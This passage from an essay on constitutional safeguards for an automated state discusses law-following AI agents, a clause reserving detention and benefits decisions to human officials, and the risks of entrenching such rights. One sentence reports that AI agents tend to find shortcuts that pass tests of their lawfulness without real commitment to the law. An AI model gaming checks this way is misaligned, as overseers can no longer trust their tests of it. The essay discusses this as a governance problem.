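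Suppose an agent controls the doors of a prison. An ordinary agent would keep a cell locked because the governor said so. A law-following agent would check for the official's signed decision and refuse to hold the detainee if there was none. It would do this at any hour, in every prison, without fear of losing its job.

Law-following AI depends on the law being good. If parliament has authorised software to detain people, an agent that follows the law will detain them. The sample clause and law-following AI are therefore both needed, because the clause makes the order unlawful and the agent can refuse it when no human guards are left to refuse. Kolt warns of a danger in strict obedience too, since agents able to detect and punish every small offence could end civil disobedience, which has often been how people got bad laws changed.

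It is also uncertain whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints and the legal basis, particularly the proposal that AI agents should bear legal duties without having the full rights of a legal person. Kolt notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test while missing its purpose, so an agent could pass every check on its lawfulness without being committed to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step".

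The greatest weakness of AI agents as defenders is that a government could remove them. Kolt expects agents in many roles to rest on a handful of underlying models, so a government would need to change only a few models or switch to a less scrupulous supplier. A constitution could require the state to use systems from at least two developers, have the ombudsman test them with planted unlawful orders, and forbid retraining without a court's approval. These rules would make removal visible and slower, but they would not stop a ruler who had his own engineers and was willing to act openly.

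A determined ruler could undo several of these defences within a week, so it is better to combine ones that different people would have to remove. A government that controls the police can detain rivals and take over regions in the same night, but it can't repeal a foreign court's judgment, and seizing everyone's shares takes time.

### Acting while people still have leverage

Starr told DiMaggio that a group has more reason to entrench its position when it has long held power and expects a change that could end that power. People who live by their work may now be such a group. If they win a right to a human decision now, it could give them courts, associations and assets to defend it with later, but once machines had replaced them, they would have to ask for it as a favour.

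Starr's history also describes how American slaveholders, who by 1860 had more invested in enslaved people than the country had in railways and manufacturing together, kept demanding stronger guarantees until the bargain that had protected them ended in war. The economist Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, concludes from Starr's book that entrenched policies can outlast the conditions that produced them and lead to crises when the balance of power has shifted. An entrenched right that only preserves a declining group's position may fail in the same way. Social Security did better because it gave its supporters new capacities.

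Drafters who act early may also protect the wrong decisions. In 1978 French lawmakers worried about computers that profiled people's personalities, and their rule had little visible effect. Today's drafters could be just as wrong about which decisions will matter in 2050.

An early clause may also end up protecting a profession's income. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949. The official reason was safety, but petrol stations that feared cheaper self-service rivals lobbied for the ban. Every other state has since dropped such rules or never had them, and drivers there seem to pump their own petrol safely. The ban is an ordinary statute that survives partly because many residents like it. Officials protected by the sample clause would have the same reason to exaggerate the dangers of software, and their association could press the ombudsman for lower and lower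 caseloads.

The clause can avoid tying the right to one profession by requiring a public official but no particular qualification, guild or number of posts, and by letting software grant benefits without an official. Caseload limits still create jobs, so the ombudsman should publish the evidence for each limit, and claimants' associations should be able to challenge any limit that only lengthens the queue. Officials will still have a conflict of interest, but they won't organise to defend a rule if they gain nothing from it.

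The risk of protecting the wrong decisions is higher for some parts of the clause than for others. As a rough illustration, suppose a well-chosen rule has a value of 100, and waiting ten years would guarantee a good choice if people still had the power to insist on it. For detention, say an early choice has a 10% chance of being wrong and a wrong rule has no value. Acting now is then worth 90, so waiting is better only if people are more than 90% likely to keep their leverage. For benefits, say the chance of error is 50% and a wrong rule has a value of −20. Acting now is then worth 40, so waiting is better if the chance of keeping leverage is above 40%.

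The numbers are invented, and they leave out the people who would go unprotected during the ten years. But detention is the safer choice because societies have insisted for centuries that a person must answer for locking someone up, so a drafter who reserves that decision is not guessing about technology. A country that is unsure about benefits could entrench the rule on detention now, protect benefits by ordinary statute, and use the intervening years to build the associations that would fight for them.

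Unions also have limited bargaining power, so one that strikes for a clause on human decisions may have to give up a pay rise or a share in the machines. Many workers would reasonably choose the money. Campaigners will probably get further if they ask for the clause together with money for workers.
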